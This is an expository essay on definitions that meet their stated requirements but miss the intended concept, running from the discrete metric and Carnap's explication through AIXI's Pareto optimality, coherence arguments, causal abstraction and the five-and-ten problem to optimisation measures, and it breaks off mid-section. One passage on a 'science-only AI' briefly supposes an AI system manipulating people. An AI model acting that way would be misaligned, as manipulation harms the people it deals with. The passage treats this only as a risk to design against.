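# Degenerate definitions that satisfy stated desiderata while missing the intended concept

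## What a degenerate definition is

A degenerate definition has every property its authors asked for but misses the concept they wanted to define. The problem arises wherever people try to replace an informal concept with an exact one, including in mathematics, logic, the philosophy of science and, more recently, AI safety, where researchers would like exact definitions of "agent", "optimisation" and "deception". The natural way to start is to list the properties a good definition should have and then look for a formula that has them. Sometimes the formula has those properties for reasons that have little to do with the concept.

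Take the definition of distance as an example. A distance is a rule d that gives a number d(x, y) for any two points x and y, and mathematicians require it to meet a short list of conditions that goes back to Maurice Fréchet in 1906. The distance from a point to itself is zero, and the distance between two different points is more than zero. Distance is the same in both directions, so d(x, y) = d(y, x). A detour never makes a trip shorter, so d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), which is called the triangle inequality. Distances on a map clearly meet all these conditions.

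Now take the rule that any two different points are exactly 1 apart. It gives zero only from a point to itself, and it is symmetric. It also satisfies the triangle inequality. If x and z are the same point, the direct trip has length 0, so no detour can be shorter. If they are different, the direct trip has length 1, and the stopping point y must differ from at least one of them, so at least one leg of the detour also has length 1. Students at Michigan State University get this proof as an exercise. The rule meets every requirement, yet it makes Paris exactly as far from Versailles as from Tokyo, because the distance depends only on whether two points are the same.

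In this example, the *intended concept* is the informal idea of near and far. The listed requirements are *desiderata*, properties that a definition must have and that people state before they find it. Any rule with all the listed properties is a *satisfier*. The 1-apart rule is *degenerate* because it is a satisfier that misses the intended concept.

Adding a requirement may not rule out degenerate definitions. If a distance must also take many different values, a table that assigns a random number between 1 and 2 to each pair of different points still counts as one. The triangle inequality holds because the two legs of a detour always add up to at least 2, and no direct trip is longer than 2.

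Mathematicians call the 1-apart rule the discrete metric and find it useful. They wanted a list of requirements loose enough to cover many things that behave somewhat like distance. One of these is the number of places in which two strings of characters differ, which is the discrete metric applied to each place and added up. So a formula is degenerate only relative to what somebody wanted, and the discrete metric is degenerate as an account of nearness but not of sameness.

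### Four ways for the search to end badly

The discrete metric is a *trivial satisfier*, a definition that meets the listed requirements without making the distinctions the concept is meant to capture. Trivial satisfiers usually apply to everything or take a constant value. If the list didn't require different points to be more than zero apart, the rule "every distance is zero" would meet it too.

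*Vacuous satisfaction* occurs when a definition meets a requirement of the form "if A then B" because A is never true. Suppose the list also requires that if two places are less than half a unit apart, a person can walk from one to the other within the hour. The discrete metric meets this requirement for the whole Earth, because no two different places are ever less than half a unit apart. The requirement was supposed to connect the number to walking, but it has no effect.

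A definition can also be informative but capture the wrong concept. The distance between two ports could sensibly mean the length of the shortest path over the Earth's surface or the length of a straight line through its interior, and both meet the axioms. For ports on opposite sides of the globe, the surface distance is about 20,000 kilometres and the straight line about 12,700. A shipping company that asked only for "a distance" and got the straight line would have a *substantive satisfier of the wrong concept*. This is harder to notice than the discrete metric because the distances vary and are small for nearby ports. When several satisfiers of the same list disagree about cases, as these two do, this is called *underdetermination*.

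The remaining possibility is that no definition satisfies the whole list. A city planner might want a distance that meets the axioms and also equals driving time. If one-way streets make the trip out ten minutes and the trip back fifteen, no rule can do both, because the axioms require symmetry, meaning that the distance is the same in each direction. A proof that nothing can meet every item on a list is an *impossibility result*. The planner learns from it that either symmetry or driving time was the wrong thing to ask for.

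### Carnap's four criteria

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term *explication* for replacing an inexact concept with an exact one that is similar enough to take its place and more useful. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) describes two steps. The first is to clarify informally which idea is meant, by separating the senses of an ambiguous word and describing cases that clearly do or do not fit the idea. The second is to introduce the exact concept, with explicit rules for its use. Carnap thought that because the starting idea is inexact, the result cannot strictly be right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory, and that several different results may be adequate.

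Lavers (2013), in *Frege, Carnap, and Explication*, quotes Carnap's four criteria for a satisfactory result of explication from a 1950 book. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most of its uses, though considerable differences are fine. Its rules should be exact. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant useful for stating many general laws or theorems, and as simple as the other criteria allow. Lavers remarks that only similarity ties the new concept to the old one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* likewise observes that the other three criteria are signs of quality in any new term, whatever idea it is supposed to replace.

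The discrete metric is exact and about as simple as a definition can be. It even has general theorems, such as that a sequence of points converges only if it eventually stays at one point. Whether that makes it fruitful depends on how one counts theorems, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Carnap never explained how to count them when any theorem has endless trivial variations. But the discrete metric is nothing like nearness, which clearly rules it out as an account of that concept.

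Similarity is also deliberately the loosest of the criteria. Carnap's stock example is the zoologists' replacement for the everyday word "fish". It excludes whales, which ordinary speakers once counted as fish, and Carnap regarded this as progress. So the test cannot be agreement with everyday usage in every case, and someone has to judge which departures are improvements. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that swapping an ordinary concept for a scientific one changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, Carnap replied that many such problems came from the vagueness of ordinary language. That may be fair for some problems, but it doesn't help the shipping company, whose question about sea routes was clear enough.

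Skipping the informal first step can do damage even when each item on the list looks harmless. In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel showed that plausible assumptions about when evidence confirms a hypothesis lead to the conclusion that every statement confirms every other. Three assumptions are enough:

- A statement confirms whatever follows from it, including itself.
- Evidence that confirms a hypothesis also confirms any stronger hypothesis from which that one follows.
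- Evidence that confirms a hypothesis also confirms whatever follows from that hypothesis.

Under these assumptions, "this coin is old" confirms itself, so it also confirms the stronger claim "this coin is old and the Moon is made of cheese", and therefore confirms that the Moon is made of cheese. The only relation that meets all the assumptions is one that holds between any two claims.

Carnap argued that "confirms" covered two ideas. One is that evidence E makes a hypothesis H likely, so that the probability of H given E, written P(H | E), is above some threshold. The other is that E adds support to H, so that P(H | E) is greater than H's earlier probability, P(H). The old coin raises the probability of the claim about the coin and the Moon together, but doesn't make it likely. Evidence that makes a hypothesis likely also makes its consequences likely, but evidence that only raises a hypothesis's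 probability may not raise the probability of its consequences, and the coin leaves the probability of a cheese Moon unchanged. The list mixed desiderata for two intended concepts, and the absurd conclusion no longer followed once Carnap had separated them.

A definition that satisfies the desiderata cannot be degenerate if they are all that anyone wants from the concept. For example, mathematicians need ordered pairs, objects (x, y) in which the order matters, and the one requirement is that if (x, y) equals (z, w), then x equals z and y equals w. Kazimierz Kuratowski defined the pair as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. This looks bizarre and has unneeded by-products, such as making {x} a member of the pair. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that this does not matter, because any definition that meets the requirement will do.

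### Tarski's requirement

For most concepts something is left over, and the logician Alfred Tarski found a way to put it into the list. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, asks that a definition of "true sentence" be *materially adequate* as well as formally correct. For the sentence "snow is white", the definition has to imply this:

> The sentence "snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white.

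A definition is materially adequate if and only if it implies the matching equivalence for every sentence of the language.

The condition rules out trivial definitions. If every sentence were true, "snow is black" would be true, and by its equivalence snow would be black. Tarski concludes that the condition also determines which sentences are true. Suppose two definitions both imply all the equivalences. Under each definition, "grass is green" is true exactly when grass is green, so the two definitions agree about that sentence, and the same reasoning applies to every other sentence.

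The condition is so strong because it already specifies which sentences the definition should count as true. The right-hand side of each equivalence uses the sentence that the left-hand side mentions, so whoever writes the equivalences must already understand the language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, material adequacy means that the definition picks out exactly the sentences that people would intuitively count as true. Tarski turned that appeal to intuition into a set of formal statements, usually an infinite one.

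Even so, two of the bad outcomes remain possible. The first is that no definition is adequate. Let s be the sentence "s is not true". Its equivalence is "s is true if and only if s is not true", which is a contradiction. So a language that can express the truth of its own sentences, and that keeps ordinary logic, has no adequate definition of truth. Tarski avoided this by defining truth for one language inside another, richer one. The second is that a definition is adequate but uninformative. For a language with only finitely many sentences, Tarski gave a definition that lists the true ones. It is correct in every case but doesn't show what true sentences have in common.

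Tarski's semantic conception of truth was meant to capture one classical conception, which goes back to Aristotle, and not everything that people mean by "true". Tarski wrote that if a world congress voted to reserve the word for some other conception, the semantic one could be called "frue" instead.

### Definitions of agency, and who might look for them

A word like "agent" has no obvious counterpart to "snow is white", but researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, still want to define such words. The field of agent foundations tries to work out mathematically what agents are and how powerful ones would behave. Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) places the field between mathematics and science, because it studies a real-world phenomenon with almost entirely mathematical methods. Its researchers are still working out which mathematical objects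 are the right ones. Their model is the theory of computation, in which people found a definition that captured what they wanted to build and could then prove important results without checking the definition against reality again. Altair hopes the field can likewise find the right concepts for powerful optimisers that stay under control and for "corrigible" agents, roughly ones that accept correction, then prove theorems about them and use the theorems to build safer systems. The field does almost no experiments because, in Altair's view, the dangerous kind of agent did not yet exist in 2025 and existing models did not show the behaviour in question.

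An anonymous commenter under Altair's post thought this was an easy way to fool oneself. The commenter argued that for every mathematical model that captures a complex system, vastly more look similar but miss its essence, and only experiments can tell them apart. Computation may have been a lucky case that formalised well. Another reader answered that Turing machines, information theory and much of Einstein's work on relativity began with thought rather than data. Both can be right about the history, but the less a field relies on experiment, the more it depends on its desiderata for distinguishing good definitions from ones that only look good.

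Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. A list of desiderata is a proxy for the intended concept, and searching hard for something that satisfies the list puts the proxy under optimisation pressure. This is why the alignment researcher John Wentworth wants definitions robust enough to withstand that pressure.

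One proposal is to build a *science-only AI*, which would work on mathematics, science and engineering. Its builders would keep it from forming *human models*, representations of what people think, want or do, partly so that it would be worse at manipulating anyone. Agent foundations looks like suitable work for such a system. Researchers could give it a list of desiderata and a *verifier*, a procedure such as a proof checker that decides whether a candidate meets a formal requirement, and let it search much harder than any person could. But Carnap's similarity criterion refers to an idea in people's heads, which the system would not model. Perhaps it could do without the criterion in the easy cases. A mathematician can see that the discrete metric gives only two values on any set of points, or that a requirement's condition never applies, without asking what anyone meant. The two distances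 between ports have no such defect, since both are good geometry, and the choice between them depends on whether the person who asked runs ships or studies earthquakes.

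## Definitions that everything meets, or that are met by default

Researchers have proposed definitions of optimal behaviour, of having goals and of implementing an algorithm that turned out to exclude almost nothing. Unlike the discrete metric, which nobody proposed as a serious theory of nearness, these were serious proposals. They looked reasonable until a proof, or at least an awkward example, showed what was wrong with them.

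### Every policy is Pareto optimal

In reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly acts and then receives an observation and a numerical reward, trying to collect as much reward as it can. A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. An *environment* is whatever determines the next observation and reward. If the designer knows the environment, an optimal policy is one that collects the most reward there on average. Optimality is harder to define for a program that doesn't know which environment it is in.

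Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that no computer could run. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward under those weights. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proved that no policy can do at least as well as an agent of this type in every environment and better in at least one. This property is called *Pareto optimality*, and Hutter regarded it as a necessary condition for an optimal agent.

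To state it exactly, write V(π, ν) for the total reward that policy π can expect in environment ν, with later rewards discounted so that the total is finite. Policy π is Pareto optimal in a class M of environments if there is no policy π′ for which both of these hold:

- V(π′, ν) ≥ V(π, ν) for every environment ν in M.
- V(π′, ν) > V(π, ν) for at least one environment ν in M.

For a small class of environments, Pareto optimality excludes some bad policies. Suppose there are two buttons and two possible environments. In the first, the left button gives a reward of 1 at every press and the right button gives nothing. In the second, the rewards are swapped. The policy "always press left" is not Pareto optimal, because a policy that starts with left and switches to right if left gives nothing does equally well in the first environment and better in the second.

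We can add an environment in which the first press never gives a reward. If the second press is left, every step from then on gives a reward of 1, and otherwise no later step gives any reward. The stubborn policy does very well here and the switcher gets nothing, so the switcher no longer beats it in the Pareto sense. A switcher that tries the left button twice before switching still does, but not if we add another environment with the same arrangement delayed by one step.

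Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that some environment will always protect a policy in this way if M contains all the computable ones. Their proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose π′ beats π in the Pareto sense. Then π′ earns more than π in some environment, so there is a history h that both policies can produce, after which they choose different actions and rewards still count.
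2. Build an environment μ that replays the observations and rewards from h. If the next action is the one π would choose, μ pays 1 forever. Otherwise it pays 0 forever.
3. In μ, both policies collect the same rewards up to the end of h. After that π gets 1 at every step and π′ gets 0, so V(π, μ) > V(π′, μ).
4. Since μ is computable, it belongs to M. So π′ does not do at least as well as π everywhere, which contradicts the assumption.

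The proof works even if no computer can compute π, because μ only has to store one finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call μ a "buddy environment". Because μ needs only finitely many states, the result also holds for smaller classes of environments, and Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), states it for one such class. Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal remains true, but a policy of doing nothing is also Pareto optimal.

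An obvious repair is to average over environments instead of comparing policies in each one. *Balanced* Pareto optimality ranks policies by their average reward over all computable environments, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. Only the top scorers count as optimal, so the definition excludes some policies. But a program's length depends on the programming language or, formally, on the choice of universal Turing machine. When the task is only to predict a sequence, changing the language adds at most a constant number of errors. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no such guarantee. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, they constructed a weighting under which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. The weighting puts a heavy weight on an environment much like the buddy environment, which behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy and gives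 zero reward forever once the agent deviates.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such languages are unnatural, but they had no good definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translation to and from some reference language only moves the problem to the choice of reference language.

Another repair is to judge a policy by its long-run performance. A policy is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the gap between the future reward it can expect and the best it could still achieve shrinks to zero on average over time. AIXI does not meet this definition, but BayesExp, a more exploratory agent by Tor Lattimore, does. Of the notions Leike and Hutter compare, they consider only this one both achievable and non-trivial. Yet a policy can meet it by entering a trap, a part of the environment with poor rewards and no way out. The best it could still achieve there is also poor, so the gap closes.

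### Every behaviour maximises some utility function

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles obey a few axioms behaves as if maximising the expected value of a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome. Several writers on AI risk used this and similar "coherence arguments" to suggest that very capable AI systems would pursue goals. A natural definition based on these arguments is that a system has goals if its behaviour maximises some utility function.

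Rohin Shah pointed out in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) that every system counts as a utility maximiser if utility may depend on the whole history. Let U(h, a) be 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The system then gets a utility of 1 at every step, and any other behaviour gets less.

A robot could run its motor through a fixed list of random twitches, one per second, such as left, right, right, left. A utility function could give it 1 point for each second in which its twitch matches the list. Over 1,000 seconds this robot scores 1,000, and a robot that departs from the list even once scores at most 999. The twitching robot is therefore a perfect maximiser, so by the definition it has a goal.

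The function needs a small adjustment if the robot can break. If twitching wears out a cable after 1,000 seconds, and a one-second pause to tighten it would make it last 2,000, then pausing would score 1,999, and a robot that only twitched would no longer get the highest score. The adjusted function gives no points after the robot first departs from the list. A robot that pauses after 500 twitches then scores 500, while one that twitches until the cable wears out gets the highest score, 1,000.

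The same freedom undermines the usual examples of incoherence. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original fruit and three pennies fewer. But if utility can depend on the whole history, an apple after three trades is a different outcome from an apple at the start, and perhaps this person likes trading. Shah adds that most of the axioms concern gambles. In a world without uncertainty, they require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes, and we can always rank the history the system produced above the alternatives.

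This flexibility is sometimes useful. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, wanted to show that the right reward function could in principle make an AI system behave as its user intends. They argued that if there is any history in which the system behaves well, some reward function makes such behaviour optimal. They only needed a suitable function to exist, so it didn't matter that functions also exist for every bad behaviour. But the same flexibility is a problem for a definition that is supposed to distinguish a chess program from a box of twitching motors.

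Shah's critics mostly defended the prediction that AI systems will pursue goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the argument as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence arguments still give a reason to expect such behaviour. Even if that is right, it doesn't fix the definition, because a pressure on systems to become goal-directed is only worth discussing if some systems are not goal-directed already.

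One way to repair the definition is to let utility depend only on the current state of the world, not on how that state came about. This rules out the twitching function if the state contains no record of past twitches. But a real robot has a clock, worn gears and perhaps a log file, which are part of its current state and preserve much of its history. The restriction therefore works only if someone decides which features matter and leaves details like these out of the description of the state.

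A better-developed repair limits how complicated the utility function may be. Shah's recipe copies the system's behaviour into the function, so the function is no simpler than the behaviour. Listing a robot's 1,000 random left and right twitches takes about 1,000 bits, and so does writing a utility function that rewards following the list, so attributing a goal to the robot doesn't give a shorter description of its behaviour. In contrast, "it is trying to win at Go" is a far shorter description of a Go-playing network than the millions of numbers inside it.

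Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They describe a system either as a *device*, by a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an *agent*, by the function it optimises. Each description gets a starting weight, which can be 2^(−ℓ) for a description ℓ bits long. Let D be the weighted average of the probabilities that all the device descriptions give to the observed behaviour, and G the same average for the agent descriptions. If both kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

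P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D).

A falling stone counts as a device, because Newton's laws explain why its path is a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A robot that repeats a single twitch would presumably be borderline too, because "it twitches" is about as short as "it wants to twitch".

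Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. An agent could have one of four goals, one for each balloon. A device followed a rule that set each move based on its last move and the type of cell in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion rules. Some paths were better explained by a goal and others by a rule, so the calculation can give both answers, but it helped a great deal that the list of goals was short and did not include "follow exactly this path".

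With no such list, the result depends heavily on how the weights are set. If devices include all possible programs, one of them is a planner that works out what an agent with a given goal would do. Any agent can then be redescribed as a device by adding the planner, whose length is fixed, so the agent description can never be favored by much. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing devices for computing time, but agents' planning would then go unpenalized, so "everything may look like an agent". To compensate, they suggest a heavier penalty on the length of the utility function, for example 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). Simplicity therefore restores content to the definition, but how much depends on a penalty that someone has to choose. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this by presenting their definition as relative to an observer.

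### Every network implements every algorithm

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what algorithm a trained neural network's numerical operations carry out, so they need a definition of when a network implements an algorithm. Many use *causal abstraction*, which requires that the network and the algorithm give the same outputs, and that changing an intermediate step of the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. The second condition is needed because different algorithms can give the same outputs.

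Consider a language model that has to continue "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". The right answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm for such sentences calls the names A and B in order of appearance and records one fact, whether the giver is A or B. If the giver is A it answers B, and otherwise it answers A. To test whether the model implements this algorithm, researchers use an *interchange intervention*:

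1. They take a second sentence in which the giver is the first person named.
2. They run the algorithm on the mango sentence but overwrite the recorded fact with its value from the second sentence. The algorithm now answers "Kristi".
3. They run the network on both sentences. An *alignment map*, which has to be reversible, converts the activations (the numbers inside one layer) into new coordinates, some of which stand for the recorded fact.
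4. They copy those coordinates from the second sentence into the first, convert back to ordinary activations and let the network finish.
5. They check whether the network now also answers "Kristi".

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree. If a map gives perfect agreement, the algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network.

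The alignment map is there because networks may spread one piece of information over many neurons. Most researchers use linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, investigated what happens if any reversible map is allowed. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network, under five assumptions:

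- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The result is possible because every input produces different activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from them. The map can then compute the answer the algorithm would give after a swap, and choose activations that make the rest of the network give that answer. The map thus performs the computation that the definition was meant to attribute to the network. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as an extreme form of overfitting.

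The theorem's assumptions are fairly mild. If one ignores rounding, an untrained transformer, the standard design for language models, almost certainly loses no information. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but it seems to hold in practice. However, the theorem only guarantees that a suitable map exists, and finding one by training might have been impossible.

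Sutter and colleagues therefore trained such maps. Their first task was to compare two pairs of vectors and report whether both pairs match or neither does. On a small, untrained network with random weights, their most complex map reached over 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. In trained networks, linear maps had shown that the algorithm's variables are much harder to find in the third layer than in the first, which seems to show where the network does the computation. With non-linear maps, this difference disappeared because accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer.

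They then used sentences like the one about the mango with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the 160-million and 410-million models learn the task, yet the non-linear maps achieved perfect accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. The maps could also align the algorithm with the fully trained 31-million and 70-million models, though less accurately. The largest model starts to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage, even before training. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

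Training did not always produce an accurate map. For one algorithm in the vector task, which copies the first vector before computing the answer, accuracy stayed around 50% with every map Sutter and colleagues used. They suspect that their maps were too small.

The simplest repair is to allow only linear maps. On the 410-million-parameter model, a linear map approached perfect accuracy only at the end of training, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, as one would hope. But this makes the definition assume that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they store some of it in other ways. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so they may also have learned part of the task.

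One could instead allow complex maps and penalise their complexity, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to set the penalty. Researchers had the same argument years earlier about *probes*, small networks trained to read information out of larger ones, and never settled it.

A more promising repair is to test the map on new material. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences, which suggests that the maps had memorised facts about particular names. This test catches the problem without assuming linearity. But the same maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, so it is still unclear which kinds of new material a map should have to handle.

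### An agent that proves it should take the smaller bill

An agent that cares only about money has to choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It should take the ten. To reach that conclusion by reasoning, it needs an account of what would happen if it took each bill, even though it will take only one. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant use this *five-and-ten problem* in *Embedded Agency* (2019) to show how hard it is to define such an account for an agent that can reason about its own program.

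Suppose the agent's designer defines taking a bill as leading to an amount of money if the agent can prove "if I take this bill, I get this amount". Let A be the bill the agent takes and U the money it gets. The agent knows its own program and the world's only rule, U = A. It searches through a very large number of proofs. If it proves that taking 5 leads to some amount and taking 10 leads to a smaller amount, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

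The problem is that a conditional statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, which is also how the discrete metric met the walking requirement. So if the agent takes the 5, "if A = 10, then U = 0" and "if A = 10, then U = 1,000,000" are both true.

That alone might not matter, since the agent hasn't decided yet and can't simply assume that it will take the 5. It matters because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can prove P. A consistent system that can reason about its own proofs therefore can't prove this implication for every statement, as many people expect, but only for statements that it can prove anyway.

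The proof relies on three facts about provability, which a chapter of lecture notes, *The Unprovability of Consistency*, lists as the Hilbert–Bernays–Löb conditions:

- If the system proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable.
- The system proves that if "X implies Y" and X are both provable, then Y is provable.
- The system proves that if a statement is provable, then it is provable that it is provable.

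Kurt Gödel's technique for making sentences refer to themselves lets one write a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. Then it is provable that L is provable, and those two together imply P, so P is provable. This argument can be carried out within the system, so the system proves "if L is provable, then P is provable". By assumption it also proves "if P is provable, then P". It therefore proves "if L is provable, then P", which is L. Since it proves L, it also proves that L is provable, and P follows.

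For the agent with the two bills, let P be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent, searching for long enough, finds the proof.
2. According to P, taking 5 leads to 5 and taking 10 leads to 0, so the agent's program makes it take the 5. Hence A = 5.
3. Since U = A, the agent gets 5, and the first half of P is true.
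4. Since A is not 10, the second half of P is true by default.
5. So if P is provable, then P is true. The agent's proof system contains the agent's program and the rules of the world, so it can prove this as well.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

Every step is valid and P is true. The agent never observes that the ten-dollar bill is worth ten dollars, because it never takes it. The statement "if A = 10, then U = 0" vacuously meets the designer's definition of "what would happen", because the agent's own choice makes the condition false. *Embedded Agency* calls this a *spurious proof*.

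The choice of 5 depends on what the program searches for. If it searched for a proof that 10 is better and took the 5 by default, the same reasoning would lead it to take the 10, for an equally bad reason. Real searches stop at some maximum proof length, so the ordinary version of Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly. A discussion of *Agency and the unreliable autonomous car* points to Andrew Critch's work on Löb's theorem with limited resources, which covers that case.

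Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. The probability of getting u dollars given that the agent takes the 10 is P(U = u and A = 10) divided by P(A = 10). If the agent is certain it will take the 5, P(A = 10) is zero and the conditional probability is undefined.

Adding a little uncertainty makes the division possible, but the answer can still be absurd. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent correctly concludes that if it went right, it would probably be malfunctioning, with bad consequences, so it keeps going left. Forcing the agent to occasionally try each action works better. Over many similar games it can learn the real consequences of each choice, but this helps little with a decision that comes up only once.

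Another idea is for the agent to look for the shortest proofs first and take whichever action they favour. In the simple world where U = A, the agent then takes the 10, because there is a short proof that taking 10 leads to 10. But if the world is harder to predict, that proof gets longer while the spurious proof hardly does, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

Contributors to a discussion of *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* consider changing what the agent can prove about itself. If its proof system doesn't include its own program, step 5 fails, since the system can't work out what the agent will do on finding a proof. But this restores the separation between agent and world that *Embedded Agency* set out to avoid. One contributor prefers to leave the program in the proof system and have the agent choose the action with the highest provable minimum payoff. This works because the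 agent can't predict its own choice before making it. To predict that the agent will take the 5, the system would have to prove that it will never find a better guarantee for the 10. That would amount to proving its own consistency, since an inconsistent system proves every guarantee, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this type can't prove its own consistency.

### Why something always fits

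Pareto optimality, utility maximisation and causal abstraction fail for much the same reason. Meeting each definition depends on the existence of something else, such as an environment in which a policy outdoes its rival, a utility function that a system maximises, or a map that makes a network match an algorithm. So many environments, functions and maps are permitted that one can build a suitable one by copying the required answer into it. The buddy environment stores the policy's next action, Shah's function stores the robot's entire behaviour, and a complex alignment map can compute the algorithm's answers. This suggests a quick test for any definition containing "there is some X such that", namely whether X could contain a copy of whatever is being classified.

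The five-and-ten agent's definition fails because of a conditional whose first half is false. Such a conditional, unlike a large class, can look completely specific, as in "if A = 10, then U = 0". Engineers have software that detects some vacuous conditions, but vacuous definitions also occur in computer-checked mathematics. A definition of a reductive group (an algebraic structure) written for the proof assistant Lean turned out to be vacuous.

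As with the discrete metric, a mathematician can find these faults without knowing which concept the definition was meant to capture. Repairing them with mathematics alone is harder, because there are many ways to narrow a class that is too large, and the choice of programming language, complexity penalty or permitted map changes which cases qualify. Leike and Hutter leave the search for good optimality criteria open, and Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the restriction on maps case by case.

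## Requirements that leave only an uninteresting answer, or none

Some lists of desiderata fail because they are too restrictive. In 2023 two researchers described what a measure of optimisation should be like, then proved that only rescaled versions of expected utility, which they already had, met their formal requirements. In 2002 a computer scientist listed three seemingly reasonable requirements for sorting data into groups and proved that no method meets all three. In both cases at least one requirement had to change, but the proof didn't show which.

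### A list for measuring optimisation

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), Matt MacDermott hoped to turn the vague idea of optimisation into a quantity, as Claude Shannon did for information, which engineers measure in bits. Intuitively, people have done a lot of optimising if they bring about something they want that would hardly ever have happened by itself, and none if it was going to happen anyway.

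A measure of optimisation assigns an action a score, OP(p, q, u). The default distribution p gives the probability of each outcome if nobody acts, the distribution q gives the probabilities after the action, and the utility function u gives the value of each outcome. EU(p) and EU(q) are the expected utilities under p and q.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had already proposed a measure that uses only the ranking of outcomes. An outcome's score in bits is −log₂ of the default probability of doing at least that well. With eight equally likely outcomes, the probability of getting the second best or better is 2/8, so the second best scores 2 bits. But a ranking leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Coming second out of three seems a bigger achievement if second is almost as good as first than if it is barely better than third, but the measure gives both the same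 score.

In a follow-up post, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), MacDermott and a co-author listed six formal desiderata:

- *Continuity.* Small changes in p, q or u never make the score jump.
- *Invariance under positive scaling.* Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
- *Invariance under translation.* Adding the same number to every utility leaves the score unchanged.
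- *Zero for unchanged expected utility.* If EU(q) = EU(p), the score is 0.
- *Strict monotonicity.* If EU(q) > EU(r), then OP(p, q, u) > OP(p, r, u).
- *Convex-linearity.* An action that leads to q with probability λ and otherwise to r scores λ·OP(p, q, u) + (1 − λ)·OP(p, r, u).

The two invariance requirements are there because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem fixes a utility function only up to a choice of unit and zero point, much as one can give a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Convex-linearity, which comes from the comparison with Shannon, makes the score of a gamble the average of its outcomes' scores, just as entropy is the average information content of the possible messages.

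The seventh desideratum was that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". MacDermott and his co-author considered "interesting" the most important item on the list and the hardest to formalise. They wanted a quantity that leads to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utility directly, and specifically did not want expected utility again.

The "not weird" requirement came from their own failed attempt to make Yudkowsky's measure sensitive to utilities. They asked what share of the default expected utility, measured from the worst outcome up, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. The best one accounts for 4/7 of the total, so achieving it scores 0.81 bits. Adding a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and zero probability changes the share to 1,004/3,007 and nearly doubles the score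 to 1.58 bits, though an impossible outcome shouldn't have such an effect. The post says such an outcome pushes scores down towards zero, but in this example the score rises.

### Why only expected utility is left

The same three outcomes (bad, good and best, with utilities 0, 3 and 4) are enough to show why the six formal desiderata lead back to expected utility.

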